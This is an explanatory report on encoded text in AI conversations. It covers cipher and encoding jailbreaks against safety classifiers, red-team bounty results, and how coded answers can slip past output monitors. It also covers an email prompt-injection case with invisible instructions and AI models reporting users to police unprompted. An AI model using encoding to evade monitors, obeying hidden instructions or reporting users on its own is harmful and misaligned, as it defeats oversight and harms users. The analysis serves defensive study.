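Decoding a text is also different from obeying it. If a user types "What does this say?" above a string that decodes to "Delete the backups", the assistant should report those words and not delete the backups. If the string is the user's entire message, it is probably the user's own request, and the assistant can treat it as one, taking as much care before deleting anything as it would if the request were in plain English.

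People sometimes encode a request to hide it. A user who encodes a request just after the assistant refused it in English shows that the encoding is meant to get around the refusal. Without such evidence, the encoding says little about the user's motives. The assistant can consider the encoding when the decoded words leave a case in doubt, but should ignore it when they are plainly harmless.

### When the model or the monitor reads badly

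The policy assumes that a model judges a decoded request as well as a plain one, which may be false. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, with and without each of two methods of disguise that people had tried against safeguards. The model answered 74.2% of the questions correctly without a disguise, 49% with one method and 32.3% with the other. A disguise may also make a model worse at noticing that a question is dangerous, although the test did not measure that directly.

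The remedy is for the model to write out the plain text first. Then it, or a second model that sees only the plain text, decides what to do. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this order in *Constitutional Classifiers* to grade automated attacks on Claude. One language model turned any disguised answer into plain English before another checked it for harmful detail. The extra step takes very little computing power for a short string.

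If the assistant cannot decode the text, it should tell the user so instead of guessing, because models can produce fluent solutions that are wrong. An invented solution that happened to be sinister could bring suspicion on someone who had written nothing of the kind. Many solutions can be checked. Encoding the plain text again should reproduce a Base64 string exactly, and in a simple substitution cipher each symbol should stand for the same letter throughout. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the Model Spec in August 2026.

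Refusing unreadable text out of suspicion adds little safety, because a model cannot carry out a request it cannot read. The exception is an assistant that can run programs, since it could run code it had not understood. It should not run such code without decoding it first.

Even if the model reads the text perfectly, a separate monitor may not, especially when the reply is also in code. Some disguised answers make no sense to anyone who has not seen the question. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argue that checking the meaning of a model's output can become impossible in principle if the model can encrypt it. In practice, a provider can give the monitor the plain text that the model wrote out, show it the question and answer together, or monitor what happens inside the model.

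### How Microsoft and Anthropic check for coded exchanges

Microsoft's Prompt Shields treats encoding itself as a possible sign of an attack. Its "Encoding Attacks" category covers ciphers, altered characters and other variations of language, in both documents and user prompts. One of Microsoft's examples is a user asking to communicate only in URL encoding, which turns a space in a web address into %20. The request itself is harmless, and a student learning web development might make it. Treating it as a warning sign is sensible for a bank's customer-service assistant, whose customers don't need encoded replies, but would be a nuisance in a programming tutor.

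Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers mainly judge the content. Sharma and colleagues began with a list of rules, which they called a constitution. It allowed explanations of household chemicals, for example, and forbade help with purifying restricted ones. A language model used the rules to write many harmless and harmful examples. They then translated, reworded and disguised these examples so that the classifiers would learn to recognise the same content in many forms.

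The 2025 system used one classifier to check the user's request and another to score the answer as the model wrote it. The second could stop an answer partway through, but it did not receive the request, so a coded answer could have gotten past it. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained the first to block attempts to set up coded communication, along with anything else that would make the answer unintelligible without the request.

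They then paid outsiders to attack a prototype. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Encoding was among the methods they tried. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gave. The prototype achieved this partly by refusing far too many harmless requests.

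A later version refused far fewer requests. Anthropic reported that it reduced the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4% in an automated test. Anthropic also acknowledged that a bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws, had turned up one universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a subject, against the first generation of classifiers.

Further testing showed that a question and its answer could each look harmless on their own. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks each new part of the answer together with the question. If a user has established that "tea" means something else, this classifier can apply that meaning when "tea" appears in the reply.

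The exchange classifier needed about 50% more compute than the earlier pair, so the final system first runs a check that needs much less. This check, a small program called a probe, uses the long lists of numbers that the model already produces as it processes text. The probe multiplies each number by a weight learned from examples, adds up the results and converts the total into an estimate of how likely the exchange is to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that, for one openly available model, a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

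The probe was hard to train because the labels applied to whole conversations, and a harmful conversation may begin exactly like a harmless one. If every word had counted equally in training, the probe would have started to flag harmless openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the most weight to the words with the highest harm scores. They also averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger it.

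When the probe's score passes a threshold, a larger classifier reads the exchange as well, and the system combines their scores:

`final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score`

Suppose the probe gives 2, which points towards harm, and the classifier gives −1, which points away from it. The final score is 1.10 − 0.45 = 0.65, and the system refuses if this is above its limit. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of exchanges.

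The probe has an advantage with encoded text because its numbers come from the model reading the text. If the model has decoded a disguised request, the probe may detect the meaning even though nobody has written it out. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe and the larger classifier tended to make different mistakes, which made them more effective together. But they did not report separate results for ciphers, and they trained the system only on weapons of mass destruction, so it is unknown how well a probe would detect fraud planned in a private cipher.

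In one test, people were paid to attack four systems. A weakness counted as serious if it produced answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts | Serious weaknesses | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
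| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The improvement is encouraging, but it is measured from only a few serious weaknesses. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have exposed about four, so finding only one could be partly luck. The paid attackers found no universal jailbreak for either of the last two systems, but experts outside the bounty programme found some for the system with two exchange classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

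### What a model may do about what it reads

These classifiers can stop an answer, but an assistant with access to email or other tools could do much more, such as following instructions it finds in a document or reporting its user to the police. The leading providers have published rules on both actions.

OpenAI gives no authority to instructions in quoted text, attachments or web pages unless the user or developer grants it. The model should treat them as information about the document. Encoding an instruction or making it invisible gives it no authority. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) similarly says that if a user shares an email containing instructions, Claude should take note of them without treating them as orders.

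OpenAI also forbids its models to enforce law or morality, for example by whistleblowing. In one of its examples, a user is frightened because somebody is loitering outside the house at night. The model should explain how to get help, but it would overstep if it said it was contacting the police. Anthropic accepts that an AI system might in principle be right to report serious wrongdoing without permission, but asks Claude to rule this out for now because Claude's judgement is not yet good enough and society has no arrangements for handling such reports.

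These rules restrict the model but not the provider, so a conversation may not stay private even if the model itself will not report anyone. OpenAI says in the same document that it automatically monitors for violations and, after human review, may refer cases to the police when there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety.

Leaving the decision to report to people makes particular sense for encoded text, because someone could hide a false confession in a document in a form its recipient cannot read. A model that decoded the confession and called the police would be reporting an innocent person. If a classifier flags the text instead, a reviewer can find out where it came from before anyone is reported. A model could also flag the text through a channel the provider built and told users about, since people would still decide whether to tell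 anyone outside the provider.

OpenAI allows its models to ask what an unclear request means, but forbids them to ask about a user's intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. Such questions would make honest users justify ordinary requests, and dishonest users would lie. OpenAI's notes on later updates to the Model Spec list no change to any of these rules. The company admits that its models do not yet follow the document fully.

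### A log that contains customer data

A developer at an online shop pastes in forty lines of a program's log and asks why orders keep failing. One line contains a Base64 string that encodes three customers' names, addresses and purchases.

The assistant should decode as much as it needs to find the fault. It can then explain that the second record has no postcode without repeating anyone's address, which would leave another readable copy in the conversation. It should also warn the developer that Base64 does not protect the customers' details, and suggest keeping them out of the log. OpenAI approves of similar help in one of its examples, in which a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for the names, class years and phone numbers as a spreadsheet.

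Refusing to decode the string would not protect the customers, because the provider already has it, and flagging it could expose their details to a reviewer. An assistant that can use the web should also avoid pasting the string into a public decoding site. If the developer then asked which customers lived alone, the assistant would have to judge that question as if the data had never been encoded in Base64.

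### An encrypted message without its key

When a reporter pastes in the start of an encrypted file from her source, the assistant cannot read the contents and should tell her so. It may still be able to work out why the file will not open, because the start of such a file often identifies the program that made it and the key needed to open it. For example, the source may have used the reporter's old key.

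The assistant should not ask the reporter for her private key, even though asking for missing information is usually sensible. If she pasted it in, the provider could read this file and perhaps others from the same source. The assistant should instead explain how to open the file on her own computer and warn her not to share the key.

Flagging the conversation would not help, because a reviewer could not read the file either. It would also let the reviewer read everything the reporter had written about her source. If she had instead asked for help getting into a file she said was stolen from a colleague, the assistant should refuse because of that statement. The encrypted text would not be further evidence of wrongdoing.

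### A diary in a private cipher

OpenAI tells its models to assume that users have the right to share what they provide, which would cover both the grandchild and the jealous husband. This is a reasonable default for most documents, but a diarist who writes in cipher has tried to stop other people from reading the diary, and they may be able to read it only because the assistant decodes it.

Refusing to decode all such diaries would disappoint families and historians in order to stop snoops, who may be fewer, though nobody has measured this. Asking "Is this yours?" would stop only the snoops who answer honestly. It is better to use the context already in the conversation. If the page mentions ration books and the user mentions a late grandmother, the assistant should decode the diary. If the user writes that his wife would be furious if she knew, the assistant should decline and perhaps offer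 to help him talk to her.

The assistant can also decode a few lines of the diary without passing them on, which may show whether it should continue. If the lines describe recent events and a husband who goes through the writer's things, the assistant should stop and explain that the diary seems to belong to someone who wants it kept private.

Some husbands will get an assistant to decode their wife's diary by claiming it belonged to a dead grandmother. Helping everyone else who wants a diary decoded means accepting some of this harm. Flagging doubtful diaries for review would not reduce it much, because the reviewer would have the same page and the same story to judge by, and another person would read the wife's diary without her consent.

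### A request for replies in cipher

If a father planning a treasure hunt asks for the clue "Look under the blue teapot" in a simple cipher, the assistant should write it. A request to put every future reply in cipher is different because it covers answers that nobody has seen yet.

The assistant should first work out each answer in plain language, then encipher it only if it would give the same answer openly. The provider's monitor should check the plain version. In the safest design, an ordinary program enciphers the answer after that check, so the model never has to compose in cipher. If this is impossible, the assistant can put the plain text beside the cipher, which most learners and puzzle-setters would accept.

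If a user insists on having no plain version, the assistant should still agree for an evening of spy games with the children, but not for a long discussion of toxic chemicals. Encoding the chemicals discussion would cost the provider much of its ability to check a dangerous subject, while the user would lose very little by reading the answers in English. With a classifier that reads both sides of the exchange, a provider can allow more of these requests than it could with Anthropic's 2025 system, which had to treat the encoding itself as a warning sign.

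If a user wants to use a cipher to hide the conversation from the provider, the assistant should explain that this will not work because the provider also receives the instructions for the cipher.

### Hidden text in an email

A woman asks her assistant to summarise an email about a conference. The email also contains instructions, written in characters her screen does not show, for the assistant to forward her recent invoices to a stranger.

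An assistant should not follow instructions hidden in an email if the user did not write them and cannot see them. It should summarise the visible text and tell the user what it found. In a similar example from OpenAI, a user asks for a summary of a productivity article that ends with an instruction to search her email for Social Security numbers. The model should summarise the article, point out the odd instruction and not act on it unless she then asks it to.

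A provider should not rely on the model to handle encoded content correctly every time. Microsoft recommends removing invisible characters before an email reaches either a filter or an assistant. It would be sensible to keep a copy of the original so that someone can investigate the attack. Microsoft also assumes that some hidden instructions will get past its filters, and limits what they can do. For example, its Outlook assistant can draft a message, but the user has to approve and send it.

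This is a good case for flagging, because the suspect is the sender and the user is the intended victim. Security staff need the hidden text and the sender's details, but not the rest of the user's conversation. The decision to flag should depend on what the hidden characters encode. The Welsh flag emoji also contains hidden characters, so flagging every message that has them would put everyone who sends that emoji under suspicion.

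### A teenager's code words about self-harm

A fifteen-year-old asks an assistant to help her write to a friend using their private word for hurting themselves, so that her mother will not understand the message if she sees it. An encoding filter would detect nothing, so the assistant has to work out the meaning from the rest of the conversation, where she mentioned that "it" has been happening more often since her exams.

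OpenAI tells its models to respond supportively when the context strongly suggests a risk to a user's safety, even if the user has not stated it. When that risk is self-harm, the assistant should ask the user, kindly and directly, whether they are hurting themselves. This is right because the purpose is to help the user, who will not lose that help by answering honestly.

OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) adds principles for users aged 13 to 17. Under these principles, the model should refuse to help conceal harm and should encourage teenagers to involve a parent or another trusted adult. So the assistant should decline to write the disguised message but stay in the conversation. It can give the teenager a crisis line number and offer to help her write to someone she trusts.

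Refusing to write a teenager's coded message does not make her safe, so a flag is justified if she seems to be in danger now. A private code word alone is not enough, because teenagers make dark jokes and their slang changes quickly. Telling a parent can also make things worse if the parent is part of the problem. The flag should go to someone trained to judge the situation, and the assistant should not promise her that nobody else will read what she has written.

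## How providers monitor conversations now

After a system flags a conversation, the provider's own procedure determines who reads it and who else is told about it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) describes the procedure for ChatGPT, from the first automated check to a report to the police. Two months earlier, the company had acknowledged that it did not tell the police when it banned a user who later committed a mass shooting.

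### OpenAI's procedure

1. Automated systems check what users write and how they behave. They include classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and blocklists.
2. When a system flags a conversation or an account, a trained reviewer reads the exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern in the user's past behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on for closer review.
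3. If the violation is serious enough, OpenAI bans the user. It may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal.
4. If a case suggests serious harm outside the conversation, OpenAI investigates further and assesses the risk against structured criteria. Only a limited number of cases get this far.
5. If a teenager has an account linked to a parent's, and both the system and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may alert the parent. The alert contains only what the parent needs to keep the teenager safe, and the parent cannot read the conversations.
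6. If a conversation indicates an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police. The user need not have stated a target, a method and a time.

For the fifteen-year-old with a private word for self-harm, the relevant step is the alert to parents, which depends on her having linked her account to her mother's. Since July 2026, parents with linked accounts have also received an alert if OpenAI closes a teenager's account over violence (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). OpenAI is also giving ChatGPT the ability to end a chat when a user seems fixated on hurting someone, and may pause the account if this happens several times.

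OpenAI does not explain how encoded text moves through these steps. Hash matching would miss a photograph pasted in as Base64 unless the system decoded it first. A reasoning model could decode a message for the reviewer, but it could also get a difficult cipher wrong. The reviewer should therefore receive both the original text and the decoded version, and know which one the user wrote.

### Whether encoding counts as evasion

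OpenAI's usage policies prohibit "attempts to circumvent our safeguards", as well as violence, threats and other harmful uses. A user could therefore break the rules by trying to get around a filter, even if the attempt failed. OpenAI has not said whether encoding a message could count as such an attempt.

Encoding alone should not count as an attempt to get around safeguards, because such an attempt requires intent. A student who encodes a bread recipe to see whether the model can read it isn't evading anything, because no safeguard would have blocked the recipe. A reporter who changes an official's name to "Source 1" is hiding the name from the provider, but she isn't trying to obtain a forbidden answer.

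Encoding a request that the assistant has just refused does show such a purpose. OpenAI's reviewers see the surrounding conversation, so they should be able to tell a user who does this from the student, which an automated system that banned accounts for encoding alone could not do.

Anthropic's 2025 usage policy was clearer on this point. It prohibited intentionally bypassing the product's restrictions to make the model produce harmful output, unless Anthropic had authorised it. Under that wording, the student would be safe and a security researcher would know to ask permission first.

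### What Anthropic, Google and Microsoft publish

Anthropic's privacy policy, in force since 10 September 2026, lets the company share personal data with the police if it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Florida woman arrested after Anthropic reported her Claude chat to police*). Anthropic also has a narrower rule for emergencies, which covers death and serious physical injury. Because the privacy policy includes harm to property, it could allow Anthropic to report a planned burglary or cyberattack, but it does not show how often the company uses this permission.

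Google and Microsoft reserve similar powers in their general privacy statements. Unlike OpenAI's post, these statements don't describe how a flagged conversation with an assistant would reach the police.

The companies differ more in how long they keep conversations and in what business customers can switch off. The retention periods below come from rules the four companies published in 2025. Providers often revise these rules, so users should check the current version before pasting in anything sensitive.

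| Provider | Ordinary users | Business customers and developers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Removes a deleted chat within 30 days, unless it needs the chat longer for legal or security reasons | Keeps developers' traffic for up to 30 days to check for abuse; approved customers can arrange for it to store nothing |
| Anthropic | Removes a deleted chat within 30 days, but keeps flagged conversations for up to two years and their classifier scores for up to seven | Approved customers can arrange for it to store nothing, except what it needs to combat misuse or obey the law |
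| Google | Keeps Gemini chats for 18 months by default, and those that human reviewers have read for up to three years, detached from the account | Keeps traffic from its Gemini developer service for 55 days to check for abuse; some cloud customers can opt out of such logging |
| Microsoft | Keeps Copilot chats for 18 months by default | May keep prompts to OpenAI models on its Azure cloud for up to 30 days to check for abuse; approved customers can switch off this storage and human review |

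A flag can reduce a user's privacy even if nobody reads the conversation. Under Anthropic's 2025 rules, someone who uploaded a diary page in cipher and then deleted the chat could expect Anthropic to erase the page within a month. But if a classifier had wrongly flagged the page as dangerous, Anthropic could keep it for two years.

Because of the options for businesses, providers treat identical text differently depending on who submits it. A bank's security team may have an agreement under which the provider stores nothing, while a freelance analyst who pastes the same malicious program into an ordinary account leaves a copy that a reviewer might read. Some checks continue under these agreements. OpenAI's rules for developers, for example, provided for scanning uploaded images for child abuse material and keeping suspected ones for human review, whatever the customer had arranged. Microsoft's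 filters can still block a message in real time for a customer who has switched off human review.

People also read conversations for reasons unrelated to safety. Google uses human reviewers to help improve Gemini. TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026) mentions reports that contractors checking the accuracy of Microsoft Copilot's image edits could see users' prompts, uploaded photographs and edited pictures. A stranger might therefore read a private letter that a user pastes in for decoding, even if nothing flagged the conversation.

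### How often OpenAI reports its users

OpenAI announced on 30 October that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the announcement left out details including the countries involved, the kinds of threat, any arrests or charges, the totals for earlier quarters and the number of conversations behind the referrals. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so it referred roughly one in a million of them, or fewer. Referrals are therefore rare, but the figure doesn't show how many of the threats were real or how many real threats OpenAI missed.

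OpenAI wrote that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The authorities accused the farmer of discussing with ChatGPT, over two months, plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. He was therefore arrested around 20 June, so OpenAI must have reported him before the quarter that the case was supposed to illustrate.

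The lawyer also objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's own messages, without ChatGPT's replies. Leaving out the replies would be especially misleading when a conversation contains encoded text. Suppose a user finds a coded note in a second-hand book and asks what it says, and it turns out to describe a murder. The user's message contains only the code and the question. Investigators who saw only a decoded copy of that message could mistake the note for the user's own plan. The assistant's reply would show that the user was learning the contents for the first time.

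OpenAI makes many more reports to the CyberTipline, NCMEC's American service for reporting child sexual exploitation. The 2026 figures below are from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, and the 2025 figures are from an earlier OpenAI report.

| | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to the CyberTipline | 75,027 | 126,597 |
| Pieces of content reported | 74,559 | 126,226 |

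The number of reports rose by 69% in a year, which could reflect more abuse, more users, better detection or a combination. The number of reports does not show how many people OpenAI reported, because the company may report the same user or picture several times and sends supplementary reports about the worst cases. A report may also contain several pictures, but reports outnumber pieces of content in both periods, so at least a few hundred reports in each period contained no counted content. The figures do not separate encoded material from other material.

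OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and a new edition every six months. It is supposed to explain how the company detects, investigates and responds to violence and other dangers, and include anonymised examples, policy changes, evidence of how well the safeguards work and "relevant data". Rijo points out that OpenAI has not committed to publishing the number of bans, the number of chats that ChatGPT ends automatically, or referrals by country.

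The most useful data would show how many conversations OpenAI's systems checked and flagged, how many a person read, how many led to a ban, how many bans OpenAI reversed on appeal, and how many cases it referred to police. OpenAI could also ask police forces what they found and publish the totals. To show how its systems treat encoded text, OpenAI would need to count the flags on that text separately and record how often the decoded text was harmless.

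### The shooting in Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI's best-known decision about a referral was not to make one. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then killed five pupils and a teacher at a school before killing herself. Around two dozen other people were injured.

OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier, in June 2025. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic that works on technology and the public interest, says the flagged conversations described scenarios involving gun violence. According to one of the lawsuits filed after the shooting, the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning".

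Human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had violated the usage policies and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI closed the account but made no referral. In a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence on 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold at the time.

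Others give a less favourable account of that decision. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, the law firm that represents many of the victims, cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact the Canadian police. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), published by NPR, describes thirty complaints filed on 2 September that make a more serious allegation. According to the complaints, OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but the department responsible for public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that public relations or politics played any part. No court has yet tested these claims, and both sides have an interest in their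 own version.

After the ban, the shooter opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. The company contacted the RCMP after the shooting and handed over information about both accounts. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it found it today, under its newer, more flexible criteria. The company also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

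The parents of a girl critically wounded in a Canadian school shooting sued OpenAI in March (The Associated Press, *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting*, 2026), and more families sued in April. On 21 September, the government of British Columbia filed its own suit in California, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026).

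The public can't easily assess that claim without the conversations. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that OpenAI had refused to give the chat history to the provincial government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). In September, the American magazine Mother Jones published what it described as the shooter's conversations, but it did not disclose its sources (The Canadian Press, 2026, *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats*). Even with the full record, a court would have to guess what the police would have done with a report in June 2025.

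Nothing in OpenAI's account of the case suggests that the shooter encoded her messages. The software found them and the reviewers could read them, so better decoding would not have helped. The important factors were how OpenAI judged the messages, whom it told, and whether its ban worked.

### The arrest in Florida

According to an arrest report, a woman in Florida told Anthropic's Claude on 26 September 2026 that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and wrote the next day that she had got a new gun. Investigators wrote that Anthropic monitors for key phrases and potentially threatening content, and that these messages went to human reviewers because they were so severe. The reviewers reported them to the police, and deputies arrested her at home without incident.

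Court records list a felony charge dated 30 September for making a written threat. The court appointed a public defender for the woman and set her first hearing on the charge for 2 November. A charge is only an accusation. The published facts come mainly from the investigators and the sheriff, and they do not establish that she planned an attack. Anthropic had not commented publicly on the case by early October.

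The sheriff told a local television station that the woman later said she used AI like a "diary". That may matter legally because, according to TechSpot, the Florida statute covers threats that someone sends, posts or transmits in a way that allows another person to view them. Her defence could argue that she was writing to a machine and did not expect a person to read it. The prosecution could reply that Anthropic's staff could and did read it. If a court accepted that reply, a provider's monitoring would help make private writing a criminal threat.

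Someone who wrote the same words in a private cipher would have a better argument that she didn't mean for anyone to read them. But if she asked Claude to decipher them, the monitoring system could flag the plain text just as it flagged these messages.

### What American law requires and allows

US federal law does not generally require companies to tell the police about a customer's violent plans. However, section 2258A of the federal criminal code requires an online service to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining actual knowledge of it. In 2024 Congress extended this duty to child sex trafficking and attempts to entice a child into sexual activity. A service with at least 100 million monthly users can be fined up to $850,000 the first time it knowingly and wilfully fails to report, and up to $1 million after that.

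Under the same section, providers do not have to monitor their users or search for such material. One reason is that if the government made companies search everyone's files, courts might treat the companies as its agents, and the searches would have to comply with the Fourth Amendment.

A provider that stores an abuse image as an undecoded Base64 string may not know what it has, and under this combination of rules it need not find out. If its systems decode the string and a reviewer recognises the image, the provider must report it. The law therefore gives providers some incentive not to look, although OpenAI does look, according to its figures.

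Emergencies come under a different law, the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It generally bars services that carry or store the public's messages from voluntarily giving the contents to the authorities. One exception lets a provider disclose messages if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury makes immediate disclosure necessary. The exception does not require disclosure, and it does not cover threats to property alone.

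Congress wrote the Act decades before AI assistants existed, and how it applies to them is unsettled. For example, the Act allows disclosure with the consent of a message's intended recipient. An assistant's provider might argue that it is the recipient because its model answers the message. If courts agreed, the Act would restrict the provider much less than it restricts an email company, and the provider's privacy policy would become a more important limit.

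Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the Tumbler Ridge case showed the risk of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. Courts could create such a requirement without a new statute if they decide in the California lawsuits that OpenAI owed the victims a duty to warn the police.

### European, British and Canadian rules

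The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, requires a provider to have a legal ground for reading and keeping conversations. Preventing harm can qualify as a legitimate interest, but the provider must weigh it against the user's rights and keep no more data than it needs. Under the GDPR's preamble, a company may also have a legitimate interest in reporting a possible crime to the authorities in an individual case.

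The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to a duty to report. It bars governments from imposing a general monitoring obligation on online intermediaries, but it requires services that host users' content to inform the authorities promptly if they learn of anything suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened or is likely to happen. OpenAI publishes transparency reports under the Act, so it evidently accepts that the Act covers part of what it does. It is less clear whether a private conversation with a model counts as hosted content. If it does, OpenAI would have less freedom in Europe than it had in Canada to leave a threat unreported because it fell short of the company's own threshold.

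Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires search services, and services where users encounter one another's content, to deal with illegal content. As passed, it therefore covered chatbots that search the web or let users share what they make, but not every private conversation with an assistant. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend these duties to all chatbots. A separate British law of 2025 makes it easier for organisations to justify using personal data to detect crime, respond to emergencies or protect vulnerable people, because they need not carry out the usual balancing test for those purposes.

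Canada's federal privacy law for businesses allows, but does not require, a company to disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. A separate law has required internet services to report child abuse material since 2011.

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026. The bill would create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, and place obligations on chatbots, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains. The text published by the Parliament of Canada would require chatbot operators to act responsibly, including by taking "measures to ensure intervention in crisis situations". These situations include self-harm, suicide and violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026).

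An intervention could range from showing a helpline number to calling the police. *Bill C-34 at a glance*, by the Canadian law firm Osler, notes that the bill leaves key details to later regulations. According to Osler, the bill does not require proactive searches for harmful content, although regulations could require technology that stops people from uploading child abuse material. If such regulations applied to AI assistants, they would have to specify whether a provider must decode text to look for images encoded in it.

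Any search the law authorises would also have to respect Canada's constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) explains that such a law may intrude on privacy no more than is reasonably necessary for its purpose. The constitutional protection applies to intrusions by the state, so it is a less certain safeguard against a company's voluntary monitoring.

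A parliamentary committee was still holding hearings on the Safe Social Media Act in early December. *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (Geist, 2026), published at that time, contains Geist's testimony on the bill's ban on social media for under-16s and its treatment of online hate. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, cited Tumbler Ridge when he defended the bill to the committee. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) predicts changes before the bill passes.

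## What false positives cost

A duty to intervene when a conversation suggests violence, like the one in the Canadian bill, would also lead providers to intervene in conversations that only look violent. These mistakes are false positives, in which a system treats harmless content as harmful. Real threats are so rare that even a very accurate system can be wrong about most of the conversations it flags.

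### Why most flags are wrong

How far to trust a flag depends on three quantities. The base rate is the share of all conversations that are in fact harmful. The detection rate is the share of harmful conversations that the system flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags. Together they determine the positive predictive value, the share of flagged conversations that are in fact harmful:

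`positive predictive value = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)`

Suppose a provider checks 100 million conversations, and 100 of them contain real threats. Suppose also that its classifier catches 90% of the threats and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless conversations. It would flag 90 real threats and about 50,000 harmless conversations, so only about 0.18% of its flags would be right. A reviewer who read every flagged conversation would read about 556 harmless ones for each real threat.

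A second check that keeps 90% of the correct flags and only 1% of the false ones would leave 81 real threats and 500 harmless conversations, so about 14% of the flags would be right. At ten minutes per conversation, reading them all would take about 97 hours, down from about 8,300. But the two checks together would miss 19 of the 100 threats, up from 10 with the first check alone.

The gain from a second check depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If the first classifier misreads a cipher as a threat and passes its faulty decoding to the second, the second will probably repeat the error. If the second check kept 20% of the false flags, 10,000 harmless conversations would still be flagged, and fewer than 1% of the flags would be correct. A second check on opaque input should therefore start from the original text.

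The base rate matters even more. The table keeps the same two checks and changes only the number of real threats.

| Real threats in 100 million conversations | Correct flags after one check | Correct flags after two checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.018% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 0.18% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 62% |
| 10,000 | 15% | 94% |

A provider can rely on a mediocre classifier to find something common, such as insults, but can't rely on even a very good one to find something as rare as planned killings.

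Nobody has published the base rate of real threats in assistant conversations, but figures from other services suggest that one in a million is not unreasonably low for serious crimes. The European Commission's *Bericht der Kommission an das Europäische Parlament und den Rat* (2025) collects the figures that companies must report when they scan messages in the EU. Microsoft processed more than 11.7 billion items worldwide in 2023 and identified about 32,000 as child abuse material, or roughly three in a million. LinkedIn processed about 25 million pictures and videos from the EU and found two. A classifier that wrongly flagged 0.05% of LinkedIn's items would have produced about 12,500 false flags alongside those two. The true rates are probably somewhat higher, since the companies can count only what they detect.

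### Encoding as evidence of bad intent

Encoding is evidence of bad intent only to the extent that malicious users encode text more often than harmless ones. Suppose that 20% of malicious users and 1% of harmless users encode text. Encoding then multiplies the odds that a user is malicious by 20. If one user in a million is malicious, about one in 50,000 users who encode text is malicious.

Suppose that 100 of a provider's 100 million users are malicious, and that 20 of those 100 encode text, as do about a million harmless users. If the provider flagged everyone who encoded text, it would investigate about a million people to find 20 malicious ones, and it would miss the 80 who wrote plainly. A user who encodes text would be more likely malicious than not only if fewer than one in five million harmless users ever did so, which seems implausible given that developers paste in encoded login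 tokens.

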